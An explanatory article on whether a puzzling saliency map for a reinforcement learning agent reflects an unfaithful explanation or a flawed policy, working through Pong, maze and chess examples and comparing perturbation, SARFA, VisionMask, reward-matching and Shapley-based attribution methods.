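# When a saliency map disagrees with a policy's action: telling a bad explanation from a bad decision

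## What a saliency map claims, and two ways it can seem wrong

A saliency map is an overlay on an image that scores each part of the image by its importance to a neural network's output. Researchers first drew these maps for image classifiers. They now also draw them for reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error to collect reward. The agents studied this way very often play old Atari video games. Researchers hope the map will show a person what the agent based its choice on. Sometimes the map highlights a different area from the one the person thinks it should. Either the map misdescribes the agent or the agent has decided badly, and a person can't tell which from the map alone.

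*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) describes, for example, an agent that plays Pong, a table-tennis game with two paddles and a ball. The agent beats the built-in opponent over 95% of the time. In one frame, the ball is approaching the agent's paddle, but the saliency map is bright around that paddle and nearly dark elsewhere. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues write that the agent attends to very little else, "not even the ball".

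A saliency map may suggest that an agent wins at Pong while hardly using the ball. The map may be wrong, and the ball may matter much more than the overlay suggests. The map may instead be right, and the agent may have a brittle strategy that beats this opponent but would fail against another. Or the map and the strategy may both be sound, and the viewer may be wrong to expect a good player to need the ball at that moment.

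### What the map measures

At each step the agent receives an observation (here, the screen), picks an action and collects any reward that follows. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sets out the usual vocabulary. The return is the total reward the agent collects. The policy is the trained function that turns an observation into a probability for each available action. When the policy is a neural network, it typically first computes one raw score per action, called a logit. A standard formula, the softmax, exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "up", "down" and "stay" become probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The value estimate is the agent's prediction of the return it will collect from the current state onward.

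In the Pong agent, a single network produces both the logits and the value estimate. To draw the map, Greydanus and colleagues blurred a small patch of the current frame, ran the network again, measured how far the logits moved, and repeated this across the screen. A patch is bright if blurring it moves the logits a lot. They made a second map, in another colour, for the value estimate. The two maps can differ because a region can strongly affect the estimate of how well the agent will do without affecting which way the paddle goes.

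### Which reading the evidence favours

Greydanus and colleagues accepted the map and concluded that the agent "is not robust and has overfit to the particular opponent". Before they had maps, they had watched the agent play and supposed that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then shot high. The maps suggested a more mechanical strategy. Because the ball and the opponent move deterministically, the agent needs little new information from each frame and can run through a precise series of moves that ends in a "kill shot", which the opponent cannot return. After the shot, the bright area centres on the ball, which makes sense because neither paddle can now change the outcome.

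That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. They inspected saliency videos by eye and did not play the Pong agent against a changed opponent, a test that an overfitted agent should fail. (Reading maps by eye is still the norm. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that researchers typically draw maps for a single agent in a few situations and then interpret what they see.) The argument also assumes that the map is accurate.

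The map also doesn't cover the agent's memory, a recurrent layer that carries information over from earlier frames, because the blur changes only the current frame. If the policy had already computed the ball's path, the ball would look just as dark on the map. In a preliminary test, the same researchers shrank the contents of the memory by 1% and found that this disturbed the Pong policy most just before the ball met the paddle. They conceded that the policy might be most sensitive to *any* disturbance at that moment.

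Later work, some of it from the same university group, makes the brittle strategy more believable but doesn't prove it. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, converted another recurrent Pong policy into a small finite-state machine. The machine reduced to about three states, one per action, and the current screen alone determined the next state, so that policy, at least, did not need memory.

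Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, looked at such machines before simplifying them so far. In their Pong machine, the screen affected what the machine did next at only one point in each round. At that point, the machine was responding to a minute difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds, although the parts of the screen that determined its response, the ball and the tips of the paddles, suggested sensible play. When Danesh and colleagues deleted every branch but one, the policy played a fixed sequence of moves whatever was on the screen and still scored the maximum of 21.

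These two results need not conflict. In a game without randomness, each screen appears at the same point in the same sequence, so a policy can use the screen as a clock. Agents trained with a different algorithm, DQN, show a similar weakness. *Does DQN really learn?* (2022) reports that they perfect a kill shot against the built-in opponent, and that a small change in the opponent's play can completely disrupt their performance.

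None of this tests the 2018 agent, but it shows that an agent can win at deterministic Pong while practically blind. A brittle strategy is probably the best guess for the disputed frame. If that guess is correct, the viewer was also partly mistaken, because the agent did not need to see the ball to beat this opponent, even though a Pong player generally does.

### Two separate relations

"Wrong" can mean that the saliency map is unfaithful or that the policy's action is incorrect. A map is faithful if it accurately shows what influenced the policy's output. An action is correct for a task if no other available action would have led to a higher expected return, which can be checked without a saliency map.

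A policy fails when it chooses a worse action, and also when it chooses a good action only because it relies on a cue that will not last. It seems wrong to call the policy sound in the second case just because its score has not dropped yet. An explanation fails when the map, or someone's reading of it, is false about what influenced the policy.

One of the two relations can hold entirely without the other. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes an imaginary language model with a heat-map over the words of its input. The map highlights random content words when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is incorrect. People who use this system would soon get better at spotting the model's errors, because the maps look sillier when the model is wrong, even though the maps contain no information about which words the model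 used.

Their case is the example in the lower row of the table, and the Atari agents are the examples in the upper row. Greydanus and colleagues trained one of these agents on frames with added "hint pixels" that revealed an expert player's most probable move.

| | Policy sound | Policy failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Map faithful** | In Space Invaders the map highlights one alien, and the agent then shoots at it (Greydanus and colleagues) | An agent plays well by reading hint pixels, and the map highlights the hint pixels (Greydanus and colleagues) |
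| **Map unfaithful** | The output is correct, and the map highlights random content words (invented case, Jacovi and Goldberg) | The output is incorrect, and the map highlights random punctuation (invented case, Jacovi and Goldberg) |

The Space Invaders entry is the least certain. The agent went on to fire at the alien, which is consistent with the map but does not prove it correct.

A faithful map of a sound policy can still look wrong to a viewer with mistaken expectations. For example, a viewer might expect the paddles to light up after the kill shot, but by then the paddles make no difference. Other cases are harder to judge. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) discusses a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which the paper's method highlights pixels on the leaf as well as on the insect. A grader who had drawn a box around the butterfly would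 mark the leaf pixels as errors, but the leaf may well have contributed to the classifier's answer. If it did, whether that is a fault in the classifier depends on whether the butterflies it sees later also sit on leaves.

### Faithful and plausible

The viewer in these cases reacts to plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg define as how convincing an interpretation is to people. They insist on separating it from faithfulness, which they define as how accurately the interpretation reflects the model's real reasoning. A follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), adds that an interpretation can be convincing whether or not the model was correct.

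They describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and who takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because nothing about it prompts the judge to doubt it. They conclude that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness. People who need an explanation don't already know how the model works, so their approval can only measure plausibility. For the same reason, one should not grade an explanation against the right answer to the task. An incorrect decision needs a faithful explanation as much as a correct one does, and a faithful explanation of an incorrect decision ought to look odd.

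So the dark ball in Pong looks strange, but that is not evidence that the map is wrong. A sensible-looking map is also not evidence that the policy is good. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, drew maps for other Pong agents and found the ball and both paddles highlighted, which is roughly what a human player would hope to see. When they made the opponent's paddle invisible while it kept playing, the agents' scores fell to the level of random play. The built-in opponent follows the ball with a small delay, so the heights of its paddle and the ball correlate at above 99%, and an agent can position its own paddle by watching the opponent's.

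Delfosse and colleagues took the result to cast doubt on both the faithfulness and the granularity of such maps. The doubt about granularity seems better founded, since the maps did mark the opponent's paddle, which did matter. The mistake was to infer from three bright objects that the agent used each of them as a person would. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, similarly argue that maps help to locate the decisive parts of the input but do not explain the reasoning, and that in this case they give viewers the false impression that the agent attends to everything relevant.

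Researchers measure faithfulness in ways that do not agree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three accepted measures. The first tests how well the map's scores predict the change in output when the input changes, the second tests whether the highlighted parts are enough to produce the output on their own, and the third tests how far the output drops without them. Any two of the three can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is a single but incompletely specified requirement. Researchers therefore have to specify what a map is supposed to show before they ask whether it is faithful.

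### "Not what drives the action"

When a saliency map is puzzling, people usually complain that its bright region "is not what drives the action". This can mean two things. Suppose a Pong agent's map is brightest over the score at the top of the screen.

The score may have no influence on the choice. If so, the paddle would move the same way whatever the digits were, and a map read as showing that the score drives the action fails as an explanation, whether the action was good or bad. The fault may lie more in that reading than in the calculation, since blurring a region can change the logits without changing which action ranks highest.

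The other possibility is that the score does influence the choice but should not, so changing the digits sends the paddle the other way. The map is then right about what influences the action, and the fault is in the policy, which relies on something that has no bearing on where the ball will land. Discarding the map as a bad explanation would mean ignoring a correct warning about the policy. The hint-pixel agent and the agents that follow the opponent's paddle are examples of this kind of fault.

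Both failures can occur in the same frame. Suppose the agent in the disputed Pong frame positions its paddle based on where the opponent's paddle is, but the map highlights only the agent's own paddle. The map has missed the cue that decides the move, and relying on that cue will fail against an opponent who moves differently. Showing that either the map or the agent's decision is wrong therefore doesn't show that the other is right.

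Researchers on image classifiers ran into this problem early. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that no empirical evaluation they could think of separated errors of the model from errors of the explanation method, or either of these from the side effects of altering the image. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, went further and called it impossible to tell whether a wrong-looking heat-map comes from the method or from what the network has learned. That is fair if the only evidence is the map and one's own idea of what should matter. In a game, a researcher can also alter the highlighted region and see whether the chosen action changes, which tests whether the region influences the action. To test the decision, the researcher can restore the same state, try the other actions and compare the returns. A policy that picks the best action for a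 poor reason will pass this second test, and exposing it requires changing the game so that the cue it relies on no longer predicts the best action.

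## How a correct calculation can highlight a region that does not decide the action

The blur test of Greydanus and colleagues measures only how far the network's outputs move when part of the image is blurred. A correctly calculated saliency map can therefore be brightest over something with no bearing on the action, even though people usually take the bright part to be the reason for the action.

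### The calculation, step by step

To score one patch, Greydanus and colleagues make a blurred copy of the frame and blend it into the original through a soft-edged round mask centred on the patch:

I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

I is the original frame, A is the blurred copy, and M is the mask, which is largest at the centre of the patch and fades towards 0 away from it. The resulting frame I′ is blurry at the patch and almost unchanged elsewhere. In Pong, blurring the ball spreads out its pixels, so the policy has less certain information about where the ball is.

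They then run the network on the new frame and compare the logits. If z(a) is the logit of action a on the original frame and z′(a) is its logit on the new one, the score of the patch is half the squared change, summed over all the actions:

policy saliency = ½ × Σ (z(a) − z′(a))²

The score for the value estimate V has the same form, with only one number to compare:

value saliency = ½ × (V − V′)²

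The frames are 80 pixels square and the patches are 5 pixels apart, so a full map takes 256 extra runs of the network. Greydanus and colleagues stretch the grid of scores to the size of the screen and usually colour the policy map blue and the value map red.

The policy formula adds up the squared changes in every logit, including the logits of actions that the agent was never likely to take. Squaring removes the sign, so a patch that favours the chosen action can get the same score as one that counts against it. The formula also compares logits rather than probabilities. Greydanus and colleagues explain in a footnote that they chose logits for the look of the maps, which were sharper.

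The choice of logits matters because the softmax depends only on the differences between them. Adding 3 to every logit leaves every probability unchanged, so the shared level of the logits does not affect what the agent does, and training the policy does not directly keep that level steady. In this agent, a single final layer computes both the logits and the value estimate from the same internal features. A feature used mainly to predict reward could easily raise or lower all the logits together.

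### A frame with three actions

Suppose an agent in a maze game can go left, go right or stay, and always takes the action with the highest logit. The screen shows a ghost and a score display. The logits are 2.0, 1.5 and 0.0, so the agent goes left. Blurring the display or the ghost gives these results:

| | Logits (left, right, stay) | Probabilities | Policy saliency | Action margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
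| Original frame | 2.0, 1.5, 0.0 | 57%, 35%, 8% | | 0.5 |
| Score display blurred | 5.0, 4.5, 3.0 | 57%, 35%, 8% | 13.5 | 0.5 |
| Ghost blurred | 1.6, 1.9, 0.0 | 39%, 53%, 8% | 0.16 | −0.3 |

Blurring the display raises each logit by 3, so its saliency is ½ × (9 + 9 + 9) = 13.5. Blurring the ghost lowers one logit by 0.4 and raises another by 0.4, so its saliency is ½ × (0.16 + 0.16) = 0.16. The action margin is the logit of the chosen action minus the highest logit among the other actions, and the agent's preference changes when the margin falls below zero. Blurring the display leaves the margin at 0.5, but blurring the ghost lowers it to −0.3, so the agent now prefers to go right.

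The display is over 80 times as bright as the ghost, which would be practically invisible on the finished map. Yet the ghost is what tips the choice, and the display has nothing to do with it. Nobody has miscalculated anything. A viewer who concludes that the logits react most strongly to the display is correct, and a viewer who concludes that the agent went left because of the score is wrong. (Whether going left was a mistake is a separate matter, which none of these numbers settles.)

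The numbers are invented, but bright score displays are common. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compared five methods on four games, and four of the methods regularly highlighted the in-game score. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* also reports more weight on the score in perturbation and gradient maps than in maps that trace the output back through the network layer by layer. It suggests that the perturbation and gradient maps, which are fuzzier, may assign some of the importance of the player's own figure to the score display when the figure is near the top of the screen.

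Subtracting the average change from each logit before squaring would fix only part of the problem. The display's score would fall to 0 and the ghost's would stay at 0.16. But if blurring a wall lowered only the logit for "stay", from 0.0 to −3.0, the wall would still score 3.0, even though left would still lead right by 0.5. A score meant to explain the choice of left has to treat left differently from the other actions.

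### Scoring the chosen action alone

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, did this for agents that compute Q-values. A Q-value is the return that the agent expects if it takes a particular action now, and a greedy agent takes the action with the highest one. Iyer and colleagues find each object on the screen by matching it against stored pictures, paint over it with the background colour, and measure the effect on the Q-value of the chosen action:

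object saliency = Q(s, a) − Q(s without the object, a)

A map that scores whole objects is easier to read than one that scores individual pixels. A positive score marks a "good" object, whose removal lowers the expected return, and a negative score marks a "bad" one.

However, the formula does not compare the chosen action with its rivals. If the three logits in the example were Q-values and the blur stood in for removing the object, the display would score 2.0 − 5.0 = −3.0 and the ghost 2.0 − 1.6 = 0.4, so the display would still rank as the most important object, now labeled "bad". To find what decided between left and right, one must also subtract the change in right's Q-value. That gives 0 for the display and 0.8 for the ghost, which equals the shift in the action margin when the ghost is removed.

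Iyer and colleagues tested their maps on 40 people, using a Ms. Pacman agent. Participants judged whether a set of maps belonged to a video clip they had just seen, and were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Half of them then predicted the agent's next move from object maps, and the other half from ordinary screenshots. The map group was right 58.0% of the time and the screenshot group 56.5%, not a significant difference.

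Some clips gave very different results from others, which the averages don't show. In one clip, 75% of the screenshot group expected Pacman to turn left for a cherry, while 60% of the map group correctly expected it to continue down towards some pellets. So an object map can sometimes correct a natural but wrong guess about an agent. In another clip, the screenshot group did better.

### Specificity and relevance

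*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma et al., 2019) proposed a score that does compare actions, called SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution). The paper introduces it with a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop and traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the tactic, but removing it makes every move look much worse, so both older formulas mark it as important. Removing a certain black pawn makes a different bishop move more attractive, and the older formulas mark that pawn too.

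SARFA has one term for each of these problems. The specificity term deals with the queen. It turns the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax and measures how much probability the chosen action â loses after the perturbation:

Δp = p(â) − p′(â)

A change that affects all the actions equally leaves Δp at zero. The relevance term deals with the pawn. It leaves out the chosen action, applies a softmax to the remaining ones to get their shares r(a), and measures how far the perturbation rearranges those shares. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

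D = Σ r′(a) × ln(r′(a) / r(a)), and K = 1 / (1 + D)

K is 1 if the rivals keep their shares and approaches 0 as the shares change. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two terms, which is low if either of them is low:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

In the three-action frame, with the logits in place of Q-values, blurring the display leaves the probability of left unchanged, so Δp is 0 and the display scores 0. Blurring the ghost lowers the probability of left from 0.574 to 0.392, so Δp is 0.182. Right's share of the probability not assigned to left rises only from 0.818 to 0.870, which makes D about 0.010 and K about 0.990. This gives the ghost a score of about 0.31, so the ghost, which decides the choice, now ranks above the display.

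The relevance term, K, is harder to defend than the specificity term. Suppose that blurring the ghost had raised the logit for "stay" from 0.0 to 4.0 and left the other logits unchanged. The ghost would then be the only thing keeping the agent from staying put. But because blurring it changes the relative probabilities of the other actions, K drops to 0.43 and the score is 0.45, instead of 0.63 with K at 1. Similarly, the pawn in the chess example may be irrelevant to why the bishop move is good, but if the other bishop move would have been better without the pawn, the pawn is part of why Stockfish preferred one to the other. SARFA is designed more to explain why an action is good than why it was chosen over another.

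The score also depends on the scale of the Q-values. Multiplying them all by ten doesn't change a greedy agent's choices, but it does change the softmax probabilities. If the Q-values in the example were ten times larger, the ghost would score 0.97, and if they were ten times smaller, it would score 0.03, although removing it reverses the choice in both cases. Because Puri and colleagues define the score as a number between 0 and 1, it also has no sensible value for a region that counted against the chosen action, where Δp is negative. The action margin has none of these problems, although it accounts for only the strongest rival action.

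Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 skilled players. Those who saw SARFA maps solved 72.41%, against 56.67% for those with no map, 40.84% with the maps of Greydanus and colleagues and 24.60% with those of Iyer and colleagues. This is good evidence that highlighting pieces unrelated to the move can distract people. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because in a puzzle with one correct move, a map helps if it highlights the pieces a good player should look at, whether or not the program relied on them. Puri and colleagues also compared the maps with pieces that chess experts had marked as important, and that comparison has the same limitation.

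Huber and colleagues provide a test that does not depend on human opinion. They start from a frame with every pixel hidden, uncover the pixels in order of saliency, and track the agent's Q-value and advantage for the action it originally chose. The Q-value combines how good the situation is with how good the action is. The advantage is the Q-value minus the value of the situation, so it reflects only how the action compares with the others.

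For their Pac-Man agent, with black as the hiding colour, SARFA scored 1.70 on the advantage. A method that scores only the chosen action's Q-value, much as object saliency does, scored 1.23, and a random map scored 0.06. On the Q-value itself, the Q-value method scored higher, with 3.08 to SARFA's 0.83. One would expect this from the formulas, and it is consistent with none of the SARFA maps they examined highlighting the in-game score. But when they hid pixels with random noise instead of black, SARFA's advantage score fell below that of the random map, so part of any such result comes from how the network reacts to unnatural inputs.

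They also replaced the weights in the network's last layer with random numbers. This should drastically change a map of the decision, because the last layer affects the decision most directly, but the maps of Greydanus and colleagues changed little. When Huber and colleagues kept the blur but scored only the chosen action, the maps depended far more on that layer. The Greydanus maps probably changed little because a layer of random weights still passes on any disturbance from the layer below, and summing the squared changes over all the actions gives roughly the size of that disturbance, whatever the weights are.

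Robot actions are harder to handle because they are often continuous movements with no short list of alternatives. *STAR* (2026), which presents a method for steering robot policies, averages a planned series of movements into one, fixes its direction, and computes how sensitive the movement along that direction is to each pixel. Like SARFA, this method is specific to the selected action. But if changing a pixel would swing the arm at right angles to the planned movement, that pixel would score about zero, although a person might well say that it decides where the arm goes.

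### Masks trained to contrast actions

The methods described so far blur or remove one thing at a time, so they miss combinations. If an agent can read the same fact from either of two places on the screen, hiding only one may change nothing. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection and introduces VisionMask, a second network trained to draw the maps. For each frame, VisionMask produces one mask per available action. Each mask keeps some pixels and replaces the rest with background. The agent stays frozen, and its responses to the masked frames provide the training signal.

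The training objective has several parts. Under the mask for the chosen action, the agent should choose that action. Under the masks for the other actions, the chosen action's logit should be lower. Given only the pixels that the mask would remove, the agent should favor no action. A penalty on mask size prevents the network from keeping the whole frame. In the maze example, the mask for "left" should contain the ghost, and the mask for "right" should contain whatever supports going right.

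Zuo and colleagues tested the masks in six environments. In Super Mario Bros, the agent made its original choice on 95.9% of frames when it saw only what the VisionMask map kept, compared with 16.9% for both SARFA and the maps of Greydanus and colleagues. In Ms. Pacman, the figures were 98.7% for VisionMask, 46.1% for the Greydanus maps and 42.4% for SARFA. In a highway driving simulator, VisionMask and SARFA were nearly equal, at 98.1% and 97.6%.

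These figures somewhat overstate VisionMask's advantage, since Zuo and colleagues trained it to make the agent repeat its choice on a masked frame and then measured how often that happened. Neither of the two older methods aims to produce a mask that is sufficient on its own. Explainer, an earlier method that also learns its masks, is a fairer comparison, and it reached 92.2% in Super Mario Bros and 97.6% in Ms. Pacman. Zuo and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to the contrast between actions, but Explainer also uses a different penalty on mask size, and they tested no variant of VisionMask without the contrast.

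Their individual examples come closer to showing what decides an action. The mask for one Mario frame highlights a piranha plant, and when they removed the plant, the agent switched from moving left to jumping right. In the submarine game Seaquest, the agent stopped firing when they removed a shark. They also showed the maps to 63 people, and over 89% found them helpful for understanding the agent, but this measures the maps' plausibility rather than their faithfulness.

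### Keeping the reward instead of the action

All of these methods test what would preserve or change the agent's action. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, call this principle "action matching". They argue that it is the wrong target because an agent learns to collect reward, and its actions are only a means to that end. If a car can avoid a collision by moving left by either 0.12 or 0.15, the difference doesn't matter. A map made to explain the exact number will highlight details that affect only that number.

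The paper's alternative also trains a network to draw a mask, but this mask should preserve the agent's reward. The agent picks one action from the full frame and another from the masked frame, the simulator returns a reward for each, and the two rewards should be equal. A penalty again keeps the mask small. Gradients can't pass through the game from the reward back to the action, so the network learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward for keeping the two game rewards equal. A longer version compares the rewards over several steps.

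Action matching and reward matching produced different maps in Duckietown, a driving simulator that rewards the agent for keeping to the right side of its lane. The action-matching map highlighted the left white line, the yellow centre line and the right white line, while the reward-matching map highlighted mostly the right white line. Yang and colleagues then removed the lines one at a time. The agent's return hardly changed without the yellow line, dropped slightly without the left line and dropped sharply without the right line.

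They conclude that the yellow line is "redundant" and that action matching produces false attention. The first conclusion follows if "redundant" means unnecessary for the reward, but the second doesn't follow. They say the yellow line lights up because it helps the agent locate itself and so reproduce its exact steering. If that is right, the yellow line influences the steering, and a map of what influences the steering should show it.

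They also trained another agent on a road without the yellow line, and action matching still highlighted the line when it was present. They take this as proof that the map is wrong, because the agent's decisions "obviously" have nothing to do with a line it never saw in training. But a network can react to things it didn't see in training, often badly. Comparing this agent's steering with and without the line would have been a more direct test.

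Reward matching can also miss the region that decides the action. If left and right in the maze example earn the same reward, hiding the ghost doesn't change the reward, so a reward-matching mask can leave it out even though the ghost alone determines which way the agent goes. Many games also give no reward at most steps. Yang and colleagues found a nonzero reward at only 1.36% of the steps in Pong. At nearly all the others, a mask that hides the whole screen would match the next reward perfectly. They maintain that their method copes with such games, and the version that looks several steps ahead should help, but only if it looks far enough ahead to include the next point scored.

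In Atari games, reward matching and action matching gave similar results. When the agent saw only the masked frames, it averaged 2,802 points in the racing game Enduro with reward matching and 2,755 with action matching. In Space Invaders, it averaged 738 and 740, respectively. Yang and colleagues soften their position by the end of the paper. They grant that action matching helps people predict what an agent will do, and describe the features from reward matching as a kind of "safety boundary" that the agent needs to perform as expected.

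This milder view seems right. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, separate three things one might want to explain about an agent: its behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and its predictions of those outcomes. Action matching concerns behaviour and reward matching concerns outcomes, so the two maps can disagree without either being wrong. Behaviour is the relevant target for a disputed frame, where someone wants to know what drove the action. A reward map can help show whether what drove the action matters for the task, but a mask that preserves the reward does so whether that reward is good or bad.

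### Reading a value map as an action map

Maps of the agent's predictions, the remaining target, cause confusion because they are often drawn on the same picture as maps of its behaviour. In Greydanus and colleagues' Space Invaders example, the value map is still bright over an alien that the agent has just destroyed, while the policy map marks the agent's next target. A viewer who overlooks the colours that distinguish the two maps could conclude that the agent is still aiming at the destroyed alien. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, the trained agent's policy map highlights the ball and paddle, while its value map highlights the corner of the wall where the agent tends to dig a tunnel.

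In *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) built a network with separate branches for the value of the situation and the advantage of each action, which it combines into Q-values. In Enduro, the saliency map for the value branch is bright over the road, the horizon where new cars appear, and the score. The map for the advantage branch is nearly dark when the road is empty, because it hardly matters which way the agent steers, and becomes bright when a car is directly in front.

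So a saliency map that highlights the score display can be entirely accurate about what the value estimate depends on. The score indicates how well the game is going but not which way to turn. An ordinary network with a single set of Q-values combines information about how the game is going with information about which action is better, so a map of the chosen action's Q-value reflects both.

A value map does not show what makes the agent play well, either. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), the earlier conference version of Beechey and colleagues' paper, points out that attributing the value estimate to features explains the estimate as a prediction and assumes the agent will still see every feature when it acts. The attribution does not show how a missing feature would change the agent's behaviour, and hence its return. To measure that effect, *Approximating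 Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares expected returns when the agent must act without certain features in one state and follows its usual policy everywhere else. Zuo and colleagues object that this kind of analysis requires knowing how the environment responds to each action, which is rarely realistic outside a simulator.

### Actions drawn at random

So far, the maze agent has always taken its preferred action. Puri and colleagues also assume this, and Yang and colleagues run their agents this way. But an agent can also draw its action at random from the policy's probabilities, as the agents of Greydanus and colleagues can. On the same frame, the maze agent would then go left 57% of the time, go right 35%, and stay 8%.

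The policy saliency formula does not include the action the agent took. It gives the same map whether the agent goes left, goes right or stays, so the map cannot explain why the agent took one action rather than another. Suppose the agent samples "right". Blurring the ghost raises the probability of right from 35% to 53%, so the ghost made this move less likely, and a viewer who takes the ghost as the reason for the move is mistaken. If the agent stays, the ghost is nearly irrelevant, since the probability of staying is about 8% whether or not the ghost is blurred.

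For agents that sample their actions, it makes more sense to explain a probability than an action. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* takes the probability of an action when the agent knows all the features, subtracts its probability when the agent knows none of them, and divides the difference among the features. That can show why staying had a probability of 8% and not 30%, but nothing on the screen can show why the agent happened to sample that action this time. If a sampling agent does something strange in a single frame, it is worth checking the probability of that action before blaming the map or the policy.

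## How a map can misreport the policy, and how to check it

A saliency map can misrepresent the policy even when it measures the right output, such as the action margin. It may leave out a cue that the policy used, or highlight something that had no influence until the researcher altered it.

### Altered images that the policy never met

A perturbation method tests whether a region matters by replacing it with something else, and the policy may respond to the replacement. Suppose an agent in a platform game has learned to duck under black bats, and a researcher hides one patch of the screen at a time with a black square. Nothing in the game looks like a black square in an empty sky, so the altered image is off-distribution, meaning that it is unlike the images the network was trained on, and training never determined how the policy should respond to it. If the policy happens to duck, the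 map highlights the empty sky, and a viewer may conclude that the agent was reacting to something there.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods for dividing a prediction among its inputs, lists several ways to remove part of an image: setting the pixels to zero, blurring them, drawing replacements from other data, and filling the hole with a generative model. The filled-in images look more natural, but the map then depends on what is likely under the generative model. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025) points out that a neural network cannot fully ignore an input. Every pixel must have some value, and even the outline of a mask can carry information.

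Huber and colleagues found that their Atari agents sometimes assigned a higher value to a completely hidden screen than to the real one. Since hiding everything can raise the estimated value, a change in the output after hiding one patch is weak evidence about what that patch contributed.

One remedy proposed for image classifiers is to mask the highest-scoring pixels throughout the training data, train a new network on the result, and check whether its accuracy falls further than it would with randomly chosen masks. Masked images are no longer unusual inputs for the new network, although Schwenke and Atzmueller note that the masks may now reveal the correct label. Retraining also can't show what the original policy relied on when it chose a disputed action, because the retrained network is a different policy and may have learned to use different cues.

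### Two cues for the same fact

A map that tests one region at a time can miss a cue if the policy can rely on another one instead, as Zuo and colleagues objected. Suppose an agent in a maze must go left or right. An arrow on the wall and a lamp above the left door both indicate that the exit is on the left, and a pellet lies on that side too. The action margin for left starts at −2. It rises by 4 if the arrow, the lamp or both are visible, and by 1 if the pellet is visible. With all three visible, the margin is 3, so the agent goes left.

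Hiding the arrow or the lamp alone leaves the margin at 3, because the other is still visible. Hiding the pellet lowers it to 2. The map is therefore bright over the pellet and dark everywhere else, although the agent would still go left without it. Hiding the arrow and the lamp together lowers the margin to −1, and the agent goes right.

Schwenke and Atzmueller distinguish a minimal set of inputs, which is just enough to reach the answer, from the maximal set, which includes every input that carries relevant information. In the maze, the arrow alone is a minimal set, and so is the lamp. The maximal set contains the arrow, the lamp and the pellet. A map that shows only the arrow correctly identifies a minimal set but omits the lamp and the pellet, which also carry relevant information.

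To study this, Schwenke and Atzmueller use artificial data built from logical gates such as "and" and "or", so they can work out every valid route to the answer. They also include irrelevant inputs. In their earlier work with such data, every saliency method they analysed missed needed information in some scenario, and many gave the irrelevant inputs scores above zero. These errors can therefore occur even on very simple problems, and a faint highlight on a map need not mean anything, though the results don't show how often maps of game agents are wrong.

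Shapley values, from game theory, account for redundancy by averaging what each cue contributes over every possible order of adding the cues. The arrow contributes 4 if it is added before the lamp and 0 if it is added after, so its average is 2. The lamp also gets 2, and the pellet gets 1. These add up to 5, the difference between the margin with nothing visible and the margin on the full screen.

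Dividing an effect between cues creates a different problem when two cues matter only in combination. In a lending example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 by themselves, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each factor in the pair, so the top two reasons listed are late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either factor in the pair would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons.

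### Flat gradients

Gradient maps measure how quickly the policy's output would change if each pixel changed by a tiny amount. They don't cover any part of the image, so they avoid giving the policy unnatural inputs. But they understate the importance of a cue that already has nearly all the effect it can have, because a tiny change to that cue barely changes the output.

Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). Suppose x is how much of a red traffic light is visible, from 0 to 1, and f is the strength of a driving policy's preference for braking. With no light visible, f is 0, and with the light fully visible, it is 0.993, so the light is the whole reason for braking. But the gradient at x = 1 is 5e^(−5), or about 0.034, so the map shows the light as almost irrelevant. Researchers call this saturation because the curve has flattened out.

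A weak perturbation can fail in the same way. If a blur leaves the light 60% as visible as before, f falls by only about 0.043. Removing the light entirely shows the full effect, but may create an image unlike any in the policy's training data.

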